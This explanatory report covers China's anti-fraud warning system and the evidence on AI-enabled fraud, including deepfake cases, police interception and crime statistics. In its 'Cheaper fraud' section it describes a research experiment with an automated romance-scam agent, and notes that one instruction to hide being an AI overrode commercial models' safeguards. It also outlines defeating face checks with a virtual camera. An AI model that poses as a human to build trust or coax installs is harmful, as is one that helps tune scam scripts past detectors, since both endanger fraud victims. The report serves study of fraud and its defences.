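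Little is public about how such models reach their results. The Shanghai bureau did not name the algorithm for its fraud models, which would run on software from another police screening tool. That tool appears to score people every two weeks with XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees. It then rescores the highest-ranked people with a neural network that tracks changes across places and over time. The bureau set no maximum error rate for the fraud models, but it allowed biometric matching software in the same project, apparently for irises, no more than one false match in ten million. Police announcements usually give the number of warnings, but not the score that triggers one or the share sent to people in no danger.

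### Texts, calls and home visits

In Chongqing, people at lower risk get a text and then a phone call, while a large transfer or a suspected investment scam leads to a home visit. Beijing has four levels of dissuasion, using automated AI calls from the 96110 hotline, texts, calls from officers and home visits. According to the Beijing police, a call from 96110 means that the person or a relative may have come across a scam. Police in Ningguo (2022), a city in Anhui province, said it could also mean the person is in a high-risk group. A home visit means the police think the danger is serious.

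Software now makes many of the warning calls. Police in Hefei, in Anhui province, had made nearly 6 million with an AI system by January 2025, and an officer told Xinhua, in a report carried by China Daily, that this had reduced the staff's workload and helped them dissuade people. At the Shanghai centre, officer Zhou Jie used to make more than 100 calls a day himself. He told 新民周刊 that the people he rang might already have had a call from someone posing as an official, about a bank card linked to a crime. A real officer who then rings to talk about fraud can sound like another scammer, and AI voices will make the two harder to tell apart.

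To get more people to answer warning calls, police use an "anti-fraud business card", a label that confirms who is calling when a call comes from a police dissuasion number. *China ups ante against telecom fraud* (Yang, 2026) reports that police send an average of 550,000 reminders a day with it. The industry ministry puts the total at 660 million warnings and credits the label with a 32.8% rise in the share of calls that people answer (陈, 2026, *工信部：2025年累计拦截诈骗电话、短信64.8亿次*). The ministry did not give the share before the change, so it is hard to know how many people still do not pick up.

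Some victims never get the chance to act on a warning. In Taixing, Jiangsu province, a woman ran into a police station with a phone that no longer responded. Within minutes, fraudsters had moved 460,000 yuan from her accounts onto one bank card. An officer removed the SIM card and restarted the phone, which saved that money and nearly 800,000 yuan in deposits. The police explained in 环球网 that fraudsters who share a victim's screen may also set up call forwarding so that police warnings never arrive.

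This is why officers look for relatives, as they did in Lanzhou, and go to people's homes. Police gave 6.75 million face-to-face warnings in 2025, according to Yang, or about 18,500 a day. Local officials share the work. Chongqing's network covers 1,028 towns and urban subdistricts. Community police and "grid workers", neighbourhood staff who each cover a small area, follow up there until the person confirms that they have stopped paying. In March 2026, officers in Chongqing visited a man caught in an investment scam and, after much persuasion, saved 1.9 million yuan.

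In Shanghai, the government of Baozhen town planned a team that would receive each warning as a work order, assign it, meet the resident and report the result. The Shanghai bureau wants software that sends these orders to district governments and checks that each one gets a reply. Officials outside the police therefore learn that a resident may be falling for a scam.

The warning totals that different forces publish are hard to compare. Shanghai's centre sent more than 400,000 warnings a day over the year to June 2025, 杨 (2025) reported in the city's Xinmin Evening News. Chongqing counted just over 10 million in the first seven months of 2026. Yet the National Anti-Fraud Center issued only 1.8 million alerts in the 17 months to June 2025, according to Xinhua's *China cracks 294,000 telecom fraud cases in sweeping campaign* (2025). The forces are probably counting different things, from automatic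 texts to alerts that officers must act on.

Qingdao's police reported giving 995,000 warnings in 2024 and cutting the share of people defrauded after a warning to 0.05%, according to a local newspaper (2024). That is about 500 cases. The figure does not show how many losses the warnings prevented, because most of the people warned would probably not have paid anyway.

### Stopping and returning the money

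Police can stop a payment at the victim's account or at the account that receives it, and in Lanzhou they did both. In 2021, an officer in Nanhai, a district of the southern city of Foshan, tried to call a Ms Li to warn her but got a message that her number did not exist. Her husband supplied a card number, and within 90 minutes of the alert the police had stopped 110,000 yuan in the first account to receive her money. *冒充公检法诈骗 这些套路一定要警惕* (2021), a local newspaper article, reports that 81,000 yuan of this was Li's. The rest may have come from another victim. A payment stop applies to all the money in an account, including any that is unrelated to fraud.

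Speed matters because gangs move money on within minutes. Chongqing's police say they now stop a payment three minutes after a victim calls 110, the emergency number, down from half an hour, and intercept the money almost three times as often. In Kunshan, near Shanghai, police using AI tools took ten minutes to trace a victim's money and intercept 500,000 yuan. Nationally, the authorities stopped 217 billion yuan ($31 billion) in 2025, according to Yang, but this total does not show how much of the money later proved to be linked to fraud.

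As banks watch transfers more closely, gangs have started asking for cash, gold or expensive watches, which victims post or hand to a courier. People's Daily's *多一句提醒 多一道防线* (2026) mentions a victim in Zhejiang who bought gold for a gang several times and lost millions of yuan. Beijing police detained more than 330 suspected couriers in the first half of 2026 and intercepted 51 million yuan and nearly 7 kilograms of gold. In Chongqing, staff at banks, gold shops and delivery firms now question customers about unusual withdrawals or purchases.

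Shanghai wants to build this check into software. A customer opening an account scans a QR code at the counter, and the system compares their details with police lists and alerts staff to any match. The Shanghai bureau plans to extend the scan to large cash withdrawals and purchases of gold and gift cards. If a customer refuses to scan, staff would enter the customer's details.

Victims then have to get their money back. In Chongqing they can apply for its return and follow the case through the city's public services app. The average wait there has fallen from 66 days to 31, and the police returned 197 million yuan in the first seven months of 2026. Beijing's police had returned 289 million yuan by late June.

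China Mobile also sells a warning service that includes insurance against fraud. A customer in Yunnan who lost 46,000 yuan in a romance scam got all of it back. The service covers more than 68 million customers but has paid only 127 claims, for 3.29 million yuan in total, so it has so far done little to share victims' losses.

### What the Center's app does

The Center's app can warn people about threats on their phones that carriers and banks may not see, such as a fake trading app from a link in a chat. It checks calls and texts against police data and warns users about suspicious ones, including calls from abroad. It can also scan the phone for known fraud apps, and users can look up a payment account, web address or social media account before they pay. They can also report a scam to the police and upload evidence from the phone, as Verdict describes.

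The app also has an identity check, which lets users ask someone to prove who they are. This function is the best suited to countering AI fakes, because a fraudster with a cloned voice can sound like a company's finance director but cannot easily pass a check tied to the director's real identity. The check only works if the victim thinks to ask and the real person cooperates, and a victim who trusts the voice has little reason to ask.

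To get call warnings after installing the app, iPhone users must first allow it to identify calls in the phone's settings and then switch on the warnings in the app, according to 西津街道办事处's *国家反诈中心APP和全国反诈电话96110宣传推广倡议* (2022). This local government office in Ningguo also urged residents to enter accurate personal information and get their families and friends to join, comparing the app to a vaccine that would bring "herd immunity".

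Officials also promoted the app hard elsewhere. In April 2021, visitors to an exhibition centre in Shenzhen had to download it and show it to guards before entering. By that September it was the most downloaded free iPhone app in China, according to the South China Morning Post's *China's most popular app is developed by police*. Its rating in Apple's store was 2.3 out of 5, and users complained of blocked legitimate calls, connection problems and possible leaks of their data. Download figures are therefore a poor measure of how many people use the warnings.

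Shanghai's police have since promoted an app of their own, Jinhu, which they built with a cybersecurity company and which also gives real-time warnings.

### Warnings that need no app

Most of the system reaches people who have never installed anything. The industry ministry runs a blocking system with more than 200 telecom and internet companies. The ministry counted 6.48 billion blocked scam calls and texts in 2025, along with more than 11 million blocked web addresses and domains. Yang's figures for the same year add up to 6.9 billion, and neither source explains the difference.

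When a suspicious call or text gets through, the ministry can send a warning text from the number 12381. It had sent 1.73 billion of these by June 2026. People's Daily's *反诈利器“国家队”再添新成员* (2025) reports that since March 2025 carriers have also alerted customers to calls and texts from abroad, showing the country or region of origin. In the same article, the police tell people without overseas contacts that a call from abroad is almost always a scam.

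Customers can also block foreign calls and texts, and more than 3.2 million people in Beijing have done so. Some carriers made this the default. Yang (2022) reported in *Text message default setting safer for users* that China Mobile's Zhejiang branch told customers in 2022 it would block calls from abroad unless they texted to ask for them. This closes a common route for overseas gangs, though they can still get around it by having local helpers relay the calls. It also inconveniences people with relatives or business abroad.

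Carriers can now intervene during a call. China Mobile has tested a service in Yunnan that plays a spoken warning while the customer is talking and can end the call remotely. The company presents it as a defence against faked numbers and AI voice cloning, but its example is a warning that the call comes from abroad, which does not require recognising a fake voice. The trial served 417,000 users and identified more than 193,000 potential victims. Unless the company counted some people more than once, it flagged almost half the users, which suggests a very low threshold.

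Two free lookup services help people find out whether someone has used their identity. One lists the phone cards and internet accounts in a person's name, and the other lists their bank cards at 18 national and more than 450 regional banks. Users can then cancel cards and accounts they do not recognise or no longer use.

### App certification, shared data and online identity

The communications industry has introduced an anti-fraud certification for apps to counter mass-produced fakes. Cui Xiandong, an expert at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry, told China Daily that the certification had reduced fraud by up to 90% in pilot tests. Yang, who reported the claim, does not say whether cases, losses or fake apps fell, where the pilots took place or what the comparison was. "Up to" also suggests that 90% was the best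 result, not the average. Certification could plausibly help with the many criminal apps that spread outside the app stores, but only if phones check for the certificate at installation and users heed the warning.

The police ministry also uses what it calls privacy-preserving technology to share data between agencies. In federated computing, one such technique, each organisation runs the calculation on its own records and shares only the result. A bank and the police could identify accounts that appear in both their records without handing over the rest. Yang covers the ministry's use of this technology in one sentence and does not name the agencies or the data involved.

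Shanghai's bureau instead wants a central fraud database that draws on higher-level and district police, data services bought from companies, the telecoms regulator and the banks. Staff would collect all the data they are supposed to, and the database would keep the original data complete. The bureau does want to encrypt the details customers enter at bank counters, both in transit and when the system compares them with police lists. This would protect the data from outsiders, but federated computing would also limit what the police receive.

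The national online identity service limits the personal information that websites receive. A user registers with an identity document and a face scan to get a code and a digital credential. Under the 2025 rules, a website that accepts the credential generally may not also ask the user for their name and ID number. Like other identity checks, the service does not establish whether a verified person is honest.

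### The 2026 AI app

In September 2026 the police ministry announced another app, "National Anti-Fraud AI". Shanghai's police built it under the direction of the ministry's criminal investigation bureau. It is available in app stores and inside WeChat and Alipay (李, 2026, *“国家反诈AI”App上线*). It combines a chatbot, anti-fraud news and a searchable handbook that it can read aloud.

*China startet KI-gestützte App zur Bekämpfung von Telekom- und Online-Betrug* (王, 2026) reports that the chatbot uses large language models, multimodal models (which can handle images or sound as well as text) and AI agents. Users describe a suspicious situation, and the app assesses the risk, identifies the likely type of scam, gives advice and suggests videos of similar cases. Neither report gives an accuracy rate or says whether the police keep what users type.

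Unlike the Center's app, as its makers describe it, the new app does not monitor calls or messages, so it can only help people who already have doubts. Someone who has spent weeks talking to a fraudster posing as an investor may have none, though a worried relative could describe the supposed investor to the chatbot and get an answer at once. Fraudsters can use the app too, and could rewrite a script until the app stops flagging it.

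## How much fraud already uses AI

There is no reliable count of how much fraud in China uses AI. The closest available data is a breakdown of telecom fraud by type, which the Ministry of Public Security presented at a press conference on 12 June 2026. Ten types make up 85% of cases, according to *10类电诈高发，警惕4个新手法！老年人防骗牢记三点* (张, 2026). The most common, at 25%, is the fake paid-task scheme, in which victims earn commission on small online jobs and then have to put up their own money for larger ones. Fake investment causes the largest losses, about 40% of the total, and accounts for most of the cases in which someone loses a million yuan or more. The ministry's fraud handbook, published a day earlier, put paid-task schemes at 21.8%, according to *小心刷单返利等10类骗局！《2026版防范电信网络诈骗宣传手册》发布* (张, 2026). The two figures may cover different periods.

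These categories describe the fraudster's story, not the tools used to tell it. At the press conference, police described a woman in Hebei who met a supposed securities executive on a dating site. The fraudster said the job required secrecy, moved her to a little-known messaging app and talked her into sending 1.6 million yuan ($230,000) to a fake investment platform. The police did not mention AI. The case would go into the same category whether a worker, a chatbot or both wrote the messages. Scams that use deepfakes can also be counted as investment fraud, with nothing in the category to show that AI was involved. NCSC's *Week 30* (2026), a bulletin from Switzerland's national cyber security centre, describes fake celebrity interviews that advertise fraudulent investments as one of the earliest and best-known uses of deepfakes.

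Of the ten types on the ministry's list, only the ninth, impersonating a boss or acquaintance, matches the popular idea of a deepfake scam. If the list runs from most to least common, as seems likely, this type makes up at most about 7.5% of cases, because the eight types from second to ninth place together account for no more than 60%. Many of those cases need no fake face or voice. In the handbook's example, a "boss" adds the victim on QQ or WeChat, asks kindly about work and then asks for money to help a relative.

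The police also named four new methods that gangs were using, and AI was not among them. Gangs now make 66% of first contacts through online platforms instead of by phone or text. They move victims to obscure messaging apps, install software that controls the victim's phone, and collect cash or gold. According to the police, gangs use the obscure apps to avoid warnings and gold to get around payment checks. This suggests that gangs were having more trouble reaching victims and collecting money than persuading them. But these methods are also easier for police to see than AI, because a victim can describe a courier who came for gold but usually cannot tell whether a language model wrote the messages.

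### Attempts to count AI cases

At another press conference in July 2026, Jiang Guoli, head of the ministry's criminal investigation bureau, described three forms of AI crime: faking identities to break into government and company systems, posing as acquaintances or authority figures to defraud people, and generating rumours. He said police had handled more than 170 cases of AI-generated rumours in the first half of the year (何, 2026, *公安部：多措并举应对“AI换脸”“深度伪造”等新型技术犯罪*), but he gave no figure for fraud.

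中华网's *普通人被AI诈骗的可能性 防不胜防的新威胁* (2026), a reposted commentary, attributes to the ministry a total of more than 300 solved face-swap fraud cases involving over 500 million yuan, with 20 million yuan in the largest. The commentary links to no ministry document and gives no period, so the figure needs caution. If it is right, face-swap cases are a tiny share of the total. According to Yang (2026), in *Telecom, online fraud cases continue to fall, but vigilance urged*, police solved 258,000 telecom fraud cases in 2025 alone, about 860 times as many.

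The average loss of about 1.7 million yuan per face-swap case is also very high, perhaps because gangs save the technique for rich targets, or because police only look closely enough to find a face swap when the loss is large. The count leaves out cloned voices and AI-written messages, so it is better read as a minimum for face swaps than as an estimate of all AI fraud.

AI could make new kinds of fraud possible, make old kinds cheaper, or make fraud harder to detect, and the evidence differs for each.

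### New kinds of fraud

The best evidence that AI allows new kinds of fraud comes from cases where someone impersonated a particular person on video. Police in Baotou, Inner Mongolia, publicised one such case in May 2023. The victim, a company head in Fuzhou surnamed Guo, received a WeChat video call, apparently from a friend who needed a company account to pass on a deposit for a tender. Guo recognised the face and voice and sent 4.3 million yuan within ten minutes. Guo then phoned the friend, who knew nothing about the request. Police and banks in the two cities stopped about 3.37 million yuan in the receiving account at a Baotou bank.

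In early 2024, Hong Kong police described a larger case involving an employee of a multinational company, later identified as the engineering firm Arup. The employee doubted a message about a secret transaction, but then joined a video conference with what looked like the chief financial officer and several colleagues, all of them fake. The employee transferred HK$200 million ($25 million) to five local bank accounts in 15 transactions, and discovered the fraud only after checking with head office. Police said the fraudsters had prepared the videos in advance from public footage, so the figures on screen could not hold a real conversation. The case shows why a video call is no longer good evidence of identity, though it does not test the mainland's system, because Hong Kong has its own police and laws.

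Other cases involve less money and mix new methods with old ones. CCTV热线12's *AI换脸诈骗男网友13万元* (2026) describes a man in Shandong surnamed Li whose online "girlfriend" of six years was married and short of money. She used AI to animate the photograph on a fake identity card for video chats. She also used synthesised recordings to stage a conversation with a "brother", who said that the demolition of a family factory would bring in 600,000 yuan. Li sent more than 130,000 yuan in half a year and discovered the fraud only when a debt collector rang. The factory story would have worked without AI, but the fake face let her appear on video as someone else.

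Attacks on identity checks may matter more, because the Anti-Fraud Law relies heavily on those checks. Banks and platforms often use a liveness check, which asks the user to blink, turn or speak to show that a real person is present. In a case that CCTV热线12 also reported, two men surnamed Hu used AI to make moving faces and a virtual camera, software that feeds a prepared video to an app as if it came from the phone's camera. They got into nearly 30 shopping accounts, stole information from them, and verified accounts in bulk for resale. The Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court ordered them to apologise publicly and pay damages.

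刘 (2026), in *【2026网安周】AI陷阱大揭秘丨骗取人脸信息的诈骗套路要认清*, describes how fraudsters can use the same technique to borrow money. They advertise well-paid jobs, collect applicants' identity details, face videos and voice samples, and then generate videos that pass a lender's face check, leaving the applicants with the debts. The source is a public education cartoon with no names, sums or dates, so it does not show how often this happens. But the method would save gangs from having to find people willing to lend their accounts, whom Article 44 punishes. The threat of punishment cannot deter people whose faces have been copied, because they never agreed to take part.

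### Cheaper fraud

Gressel and colleagues asked 34 people who had worked in the scam business about AI between late 2024 and 2025, and all 34 said they used it in their daily work. Language tools and short face-swapped video calls were routine, described by at least 75% of them. Automated greetings, shared prompt libraries and one worker running several AI-written chats were still experimental, mentioned by fewer than 35%. Nobody described a scam in which AI handled the whole trust-building stage.

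The researchers found their interviewees through charities, survivor networks and field contacts, and many had escaped from compounds. The result therefore mainly reflects large compounds in Southeast Asia and is weak evidence about the smaller operations inside China. It also does not mean that all fraud from those compounds depends on AI, because a worker who polishes a few sentences in ChatGPT counts as a user, just as a gang that had replaced half its staff with AI would.

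Their week-long experiment shows what automation could do. In it, 46% of volunteers installed an app when an AI partner asked them to, compared with 18% when a human partner did. The researchers built an agent that started each day with a persona, a plan for the conversation, summaries of earlier days and the last 20 messages. Another component made its replies look human by splitting long texts, adding small typing errors and delaying them. The agent went offline at night and restarted conversations that had gone quiet. A single instruction not to reveal that it was an AI overrode the safeguards in the underlying commercial models.

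Volunteers sent between 70% and 80% of their messages to the AI partner and reported significantly more emotional trust in it. One described it as a very good listener. Differences in the partners' perceived reliability and on a separate scale of online trust were not statistically significant.

The volunteers had agreed to chat with both partners for at least 15 minutes a day, while most real targets ignore a message from a stranger. The result therefore applies only to people who have already started talking. The experiment also involved no money.

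Trafficked workers still cost gangs less than AI, but they may be getting scarce. According to 张's report, the ministry's 2026 handbook says police pressure has left overseas gangs short of workers.

INTERPOL (2026), the international police organisation, says AI-enhanced fraud is 4.5 times more profitable than traditional methods. This figure compares gangs that use AI with gangs that do not. If the richer and better organised gangs adopted AI first, they would have earned more anyway, and the tools explain only part of the gap. INTERPOL also says AI agents can plan and carry out a complete fraud campaign on their own. This claim is about what the software can do, and the interviews with insiders, which ended in 2025, found no gang that had used it this way.

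AI has also made some fraud easy enough for ordinary customers to commit. *China's anti-fraud app uses AI to combat fake content* (Cao, 2026) describes buyers who send online shops AI-generated photographs of damaged goods to get refunds without returning anything. A fig grower in Hebei surnamed Zhang mailed a healthy sapling in moist soil, and two days later the buyer sent a picture of a yellow, lifeless plant. Zhang noticed that its leaves were not wrinkled and drooping like those of a dried-out plant. The platform sided with the buyer, and Zhang closed the shop. Other sellers received photographs of several hangers that had all broken in the same place.

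Anyone with photo-editing skills could have faked such a picture ten years ago, but few would have bothered just to get a refund on a sapling. State television called these refund claims civil fraud, so many of them will never reach the police or appear in crime figures.

### Can people or software spot the fake?

Researchers have mostly used voices to study whether people can tell AI fakes from genuine recordings. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026), the largest listening test, collected 35,532 judgements from 1,768 people on recordings that were either genuine or made by one of 138 voice systems. Listeners identified 71.2% of the fakes, almost the same as the 72.9% in a 2021 study, but recognised only 64.1% of the genuine recordings, down from 72.7%. The two studies used different listeners and voice systems, which may explain part of the change.

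Listeners with these rates would be of little help on real phone calls, because most callers are genuine. If one call in a thousand used a cloned voice, then out of 100,000 calls they would catch 71 of the 100 fakes but also reject about 35,900 genuine callers. Only about one in 500 of the rejected calls would be fake.

Listeners do worse when the recordings resemble scams. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), people heard 16 excerpts from simulated scam calls, some voiced by AI and some by humans, and did worse than chance at telling which were which. They took hesitations, pauses and emotion as signs of a human speaker, but modern systems can produce all three. Knowing the person being copied does not seem to help much. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) reviews earlier tests, and people scored between 60% and 80% in many of them. In one,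 researchers cloned the voice of a professor the participants knew, and the participants spotted the clone only 37% of the time. Training improved people's scores, but a background in computing did not.

For fraud, a more relevant test is whether the clone sounds like the right person. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) reports an experiment by Barrington and colleagues in which participants took a clone and the real speaker for the same person about 80% of the time. When asked whether a voice was AI, they were right about 60% of the time. All of them knew that some of the voices might be fake, a warning that a grandparent answering the phone doesn't have.

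Software is better than people at detecting fake speech from voice systems it was trained on. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* notes that detectors often fail on other systems, and gangs can switch to a new one whenever it comes out. In the survey's comparison, people and machines each had strengths and weaknesses, some of them shared.

Text is even harder to detect, because a friendly message contains nothing harmful. Gressel and colleagues ran romance-scam conversations through three widely used content filters, Llama Guard 3, Google's Perspective and OpenAI's moderation tool, and the filters flagged none of them. This was predictable, since these tools look for content such as hate speech and threats. A filter that looked for the pattern of a scam over several weeks might do better, but it would have to read people's private conversations for that long.

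In May 2026 the Center's app added a function that checks suspicious text, images, audio and video uploaded by users for traces left by AI tools. Lan Jun, an algorithm specialist at an online platform, told state television that such checks use large models that have learned the patterns of AI content and look for physical flaws, garbled text and faulty logic. Lan said developers try to keep false identifications low, and advised users to treat the result as one aid to their own judgement. Neither Cao nor 何 gives an error rate.

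Even a perfect scam detector would help only people willing to believe it. *I Don't Think It's a Scam* (Wang, Vu et al., 2026) studied posts about scams on older people from the Chinese forum Baidu Tieba. In 41.9% of the 1,057 posts where a relative had confronted the older person, that person went on believing in the scam. The true rate may be lower, because families whose warnings worked straight away may be less likely to post. Most of the posts do not concern AI, but they show that detecting a scam and stopping the payment are separate problems.

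### Controls that do not depend on spotting the fake

In most of the cases above, something outside the call exposed the fraud, so nobody had to tell a cloned voice from a real one. Guo phoned the friend, the employee in Hong Kong asked head office, and a debt collector called Li. The commentary on 中华网 describes a small-business owner, Qiu Jie, who was playing an online game when a familiar voice in the chat channel asked to borrow 5,000 yuan. Qiu checked the friend list, saw that the friend had logged off, and did not send the money.

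Payment controls work the same way. The money in the Baotou case had to go into a bank account, and police saved 78% of it by freezing that account, which didn't require knowing anything about the video. They acted in time because Guo realised the mistake quickly. The victim of a long romance scam may not find out for months, and by then the money is gone.

Police also look for warning signs in how a call is made. Jiang listed frequent video calls from strangers, silent calls that record whoever answers, repeated collection of someone's face images within a short time, and video requests from abroad. Making a fake more realistic does not hide these signs, but a call that seems to come from a friend, as Guo's did, would trigger few of them.

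The controls on apps also work fairly well against AI. An AI tool can copy the look of a bank's app in minutes, but it cannot give the copy the bank's anti-fraud certification label. Yang reports that the scheme covers more than 100 apps and that the number of fake versions of them has fallen by more than 90%. This figure comes from an official and counts only copies of the labelled apps, not investment platforms that gangs invent. A label on a real bank's app also does not protect someone who thinks they have found a new trading site.

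Face checks are the weak point, as the Hangzhou case shows. Once a fake face passes one, the account is in a real person's name and appears legitimate in every later check. In-person checks would avoid this but would be somewhat less convenient for honest customers.

Fake voices also make it harder for the police to warn people by phone. If people now mistake more than a third of genuine recordings for fakes, some will hang up on real officers. The caller label and home visits help because neither depends on how the voice sounds.

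## What the official crime figures show

Telecom fraud in China appears to be falling even though AI has made parts of it cheaper. *开局起步“十五五”丨公安部：上半年刑事案件同比下降16.5%，电诈发案连续9个月同比下降* (袁, 2026) reports figures that Qi Yanjun, the vice-minister in charge of the police ministry's daily work, presented in July 2026. Police recorded 15.6% fewer telecom fraud cases in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, and cases had fallen year on year in each of the nine months since October 2025. People's Daily's *上半年我国刑事案件、治安案件数同比下降，我国社会稳定形势持续向好* (2026) reports the ministry's conclusion that it had "basically reversed" the high incidence of this crime. Six weeks earlier, at the press conference Yang covered, Zhu Lei, deputy director of the ministry's criminal investigation bureau, was more cautious, saying that such fraud was persistent and still frequent.

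If AI is creating new victims, something else has lowered the recorded total by more than AI has raised it. The anti-fraud system is one possible cause, but there are several others.

### Recorded cases, solved cases and prosecutions

When a victim reports a fraud, police decide whether to open a criminal case. Cases they open count as recorded, and those they later clear also count as solved. Prosecutors count defendants rather than cases, and a single defendant may have had hundreds of victims.

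In its 2026 announcements, the ministry gave the number of telecom fraud cases solved but only the percentage change in cases recorded. It did publish a count for "traditional" theft, robbery and fraud, which was 307,000 in the first half of the year. It must also have a count of recorded telecom fraud cases, since it calculated that they fell by 15.6%. The ministry also published the share of telecom fraud losses that comes from fake investment, but not total losses.

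| Period | Solved telecom fraud cases | Recorded telecom fraud cases, year on year | All recorded crime, year on year | Money stopped | People prosecuted for telecom fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 441,000 | – | – | – | – |
| 2022 and 2023 | about 440,000 a year (estimate) | – | – | – | – |
| 2024 | 294,000 | – | – | about 236 billion yuan (ten months) | – |
| 2025 | 258,000 | down each month from October | down 12.8% | 217 billion yuan | 69,000 |
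| January–June 2026 | – | down 15.6% | down 16.5% | – | 32,000 |

The estimate for 2022 and 2023 comes from a running total in *Crackdown on telecom fraud yields results* (Wang, 2025), which reports that police solved about 1.74 million cases between the start of 2021 and July 2025. Subtracting the figures for 2021 and 2024 leaves about a million for 2022, 2023 and the first part of 2025. If police had solved half of the 2025 cases by July, the average for 2022 and 2023 was about 440,000 a year. Even if they had solved all of the 2025 cases by then, the average was still about 370,000. So the largest drop in solved cases, of roughly a third, came in 2024.

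The ministry's July announcement gave a single percentage for the first half of 2026 and no monthly figures, so it doesn't show whether the fall was speeding up or slowing. The run of year-on-year falls began in October 2025, which implies that cases in September were level with or above those of a year earlier.

The prosecution figures come from the Supreme People's Procuratorate's March 2026 report to the national legislature and China Daily's *China's procuratorates intensify cyberspace governance* (2026). The 32,000 people prosecuted in the first half of 2026 were 7% fewer than half the 2025 total. Prosecutors often charge people long after the crime, so these figures are a poor guide to how much fraud occurred in the same period.

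### Why solved cases cannot measure prevention

Every solved case has a victim whom the system did not protect, so the number of solved cases should fall when warnings prevent fraud. It should also fall when police put less effort into solving cases.

Police solved 12% fewer cases in 2025 than in 2024, which could reflect either worse detective work or better detective work on fewer crimes. Leaving aside cases carried over from earlier years, the share of recorded cases that police solved fell by about 12% if the number of recorded cases stayed level. If recorded cases fell by 17.4%, as police in Guangdong province reported for fraud there, that share rose by about 6%.

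It could also come from a change in the kind of work police do. In 2025 they arrested 542 ringleaders, financiers and other key members of fraud gangs. Pursuing a financier abroad takes far more effort than arresting a courier at home and may clear fewer cases in the same year. When police seize a gang's records, they may be able to close many old cases at once, so the date of one raid could shift thousands of cases from one year's total to the next.

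Rule changes can also affect the figures. In 2025 China's top court, top prosecution office and police ministry issued new guidance on cases of aiding cybercrime, the offence that courts have used against people who lend out their bank accounts. The prosecution office reported that the number of people prosecuted for it fell by 61.7% that year, to 31,622. The trade in accounts is unlikely to have shrunk that much in 12 months. Prosecutions for fraud of all kinds, which the guidance did not single out, fell by 7.7%.

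### How much money the police stopped

Xinhua reported in *China solves 258,000 telecom, online fraud cases in 2025* (2026) that police froze "over 21.7 million yuan" in 2025. Malaysia's Bernama gave the same figure in *China Records 12.8 Pct Drop In Criminal Cases* (2026), a reprint of a Xinhua report. A month later, China Daily put the amount at 217.07 billion yuan, about 10,000 times as much.

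The larger figure is correct. The ministry's total is 2,170.7 *yi* (units of 100 million), or 217.07 billion yuan. Misreading *yi* as *wan* (10,000) gives the smaller figure, 21.7 million yuan. That would mean police froze 84 yuan ($12) for each case they solved, and it is less than the 60 million yuan that police in Beijing alone intercepted that year in a campaign against couriers who move the money by hand.

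The correct figure is also hard to explain. It works out to about 840,000 yuan per solved case, while victims of Yu's gold-trading gang, who fell for one of the costliest kinds of scam, lost an average of 157,000 yuan each. Part of the gap must come from frauds that police stopped or never solved, and some probably comes from unrelated money in the frozen accounts. The total may also count the same money more than once if police froze it at several points along a chain of accounts.

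Figures from elsewhere suggest how loosely officials can count intercepted money. Bank of Russia's *Countering fraudulent transactions* (2025) reports that Russian banks prevented thefts of 3.4 trillion roubles in one quarter, while fraudsters stole 6.3 billion. The prevented sum is 540 times the stolen one, so it makes sense only as a total of blocked transfers, not as an estimate of what customers would have lost. By contrast, INTERPOL's *Over 5,800 arrests, USD 293 million intercepted in global fraud bust* (2026) describes an operation in 97 countries and territories that intercepted less than 1% of China's annual figure in three and a half months.

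The trend in the Chinese figure may be more useful than its size. The authorities stopped about 23.6 billion yuan a month in the first ten months of 2024 and 18.1 billion a month in 2025, a 23% drop. This could reflect less fraud, but also more precise freezes or gangs switching to cash and gold.

Totals for blocked services also measure activity. Yang reports that by the end of 2025 the authorities had dealt with nearly 200 million high-risk phone cards and more than 400 million internet accounts. That is about 775 cards for every case that police solved in 2025, so most of the cards cannot have been about to be used for fraud.

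### Beijing and Guangdong

Beijing shows most clearly why solved and recorded cases should be listed separately. Cao (2026), in *Telecom fraud losses fall in Beijing as police step up crackdown*, reports that frauds reported to the city's police and the losses from them fell sharply in 2025, while solved cases and detentions rose significantly. Someone who saw only the solved cases might conclude that fraud was getting worse.

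Beijing police gave no percentages for 2025, but they reported that cases from January to late June 2026 were 55.4% lower than a year earlier and losses 55.8% lower (Cao, 2026, *Beijing intensifies crackdown on telecom fraud networks*). The fall in cases was more than three times the national fall.

Events abroad alone do not easily explain this gap. A gang in Cambodia can call Beijing as easily as any other Chinese city, so closing it down should help the whole country. Something in Beijing probably made a difference as well. The city issues graded warnings and urges residents to block calls from abroad, and in 2025 its police arrested more than 600 people who had come home from scam work overseas. Any of these measures could have helped, or the city may have changed how it records cases. A single large fall in the capital, where police have more resources than in most places, does not show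 that the same measures would work as well in a poor rural county.

Guangdong, the southern province that borders Hong Kong, reported a smaller improvement. Newsgd's *Guangdong police prevent and recover billions from telecom fraud* reports that fraud fell by 17.4% in 2025 and related crimes by 11.4%. The article does not specify whether the first figure covers only telecom fraud. The police also stopped 749 people from being lured abroad to work for gangs.

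Beijing's and Guangdong's police estimates of prevented losses do not look comparable. Beijing's police claimed to have prevented more than 3 billion yuan of losses in under six months. Guangdong's police claimed 3.07 billion for all of 2025, including money they recovered, in a province with more than five times as many people. Beijing's warnings may be far more effective, but it is more likely that its police count a larger share of the money in their cases as saved.

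Home visits provide another rough test of whether more warnings caused the national fall in cases. Qi reported that officers dissuaded 2.93 million people face to face in the first half of 2026, about 13% below the half-year average for 2025, when they gave 6.75 million face-to-face warnings. This rules out the explanation that fraud fell because police made more home visits. The decline in visits is only weak evidence against the warnings themselves, because fewer frauds would also produce fewer alerts to follow up.

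### Raids on the compounds

China's police have put much of their recent effort into scam compounds abroad. Since 2023 they have worked with Myanmar to break up four family-run gangs in Kokang, a region on the Chinese border whose armed groups protected the trade. Chinese prosecutors charged 285 members of the gangs with crimes including fraud and murder. By the end of 2025, courts in two of the cases had sentenced a total of 16 people to death without reprieve.

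The campaign then moved south to Myawaddy, on Myanmar's border with Thailand. According to China Daily, Myanmar sent back 2,876 suspects through Thailand in February and March 2025, more than 920 others in the spring, and 952 after an inspection in December, when the authorities also tore down buildings in the compounds KK Park and Asia Pacific New City. In all, Myanmar handed over more than 7,600 Chinese suspects from Myawaddy that year. The campaign next turned to Cambodia, which had sent back more than 20,000 suspects by mid-June, according to Xinhua's *Key member of telecom fraud syndicate repatriated to China from Cambodia* (2026). Xinhua's *China's telecom fraud cases fall for 8 straight months* (2026) credits these joint operations with the capture of two of the best-known bosses, Chen Zhi and She Zhijiang.

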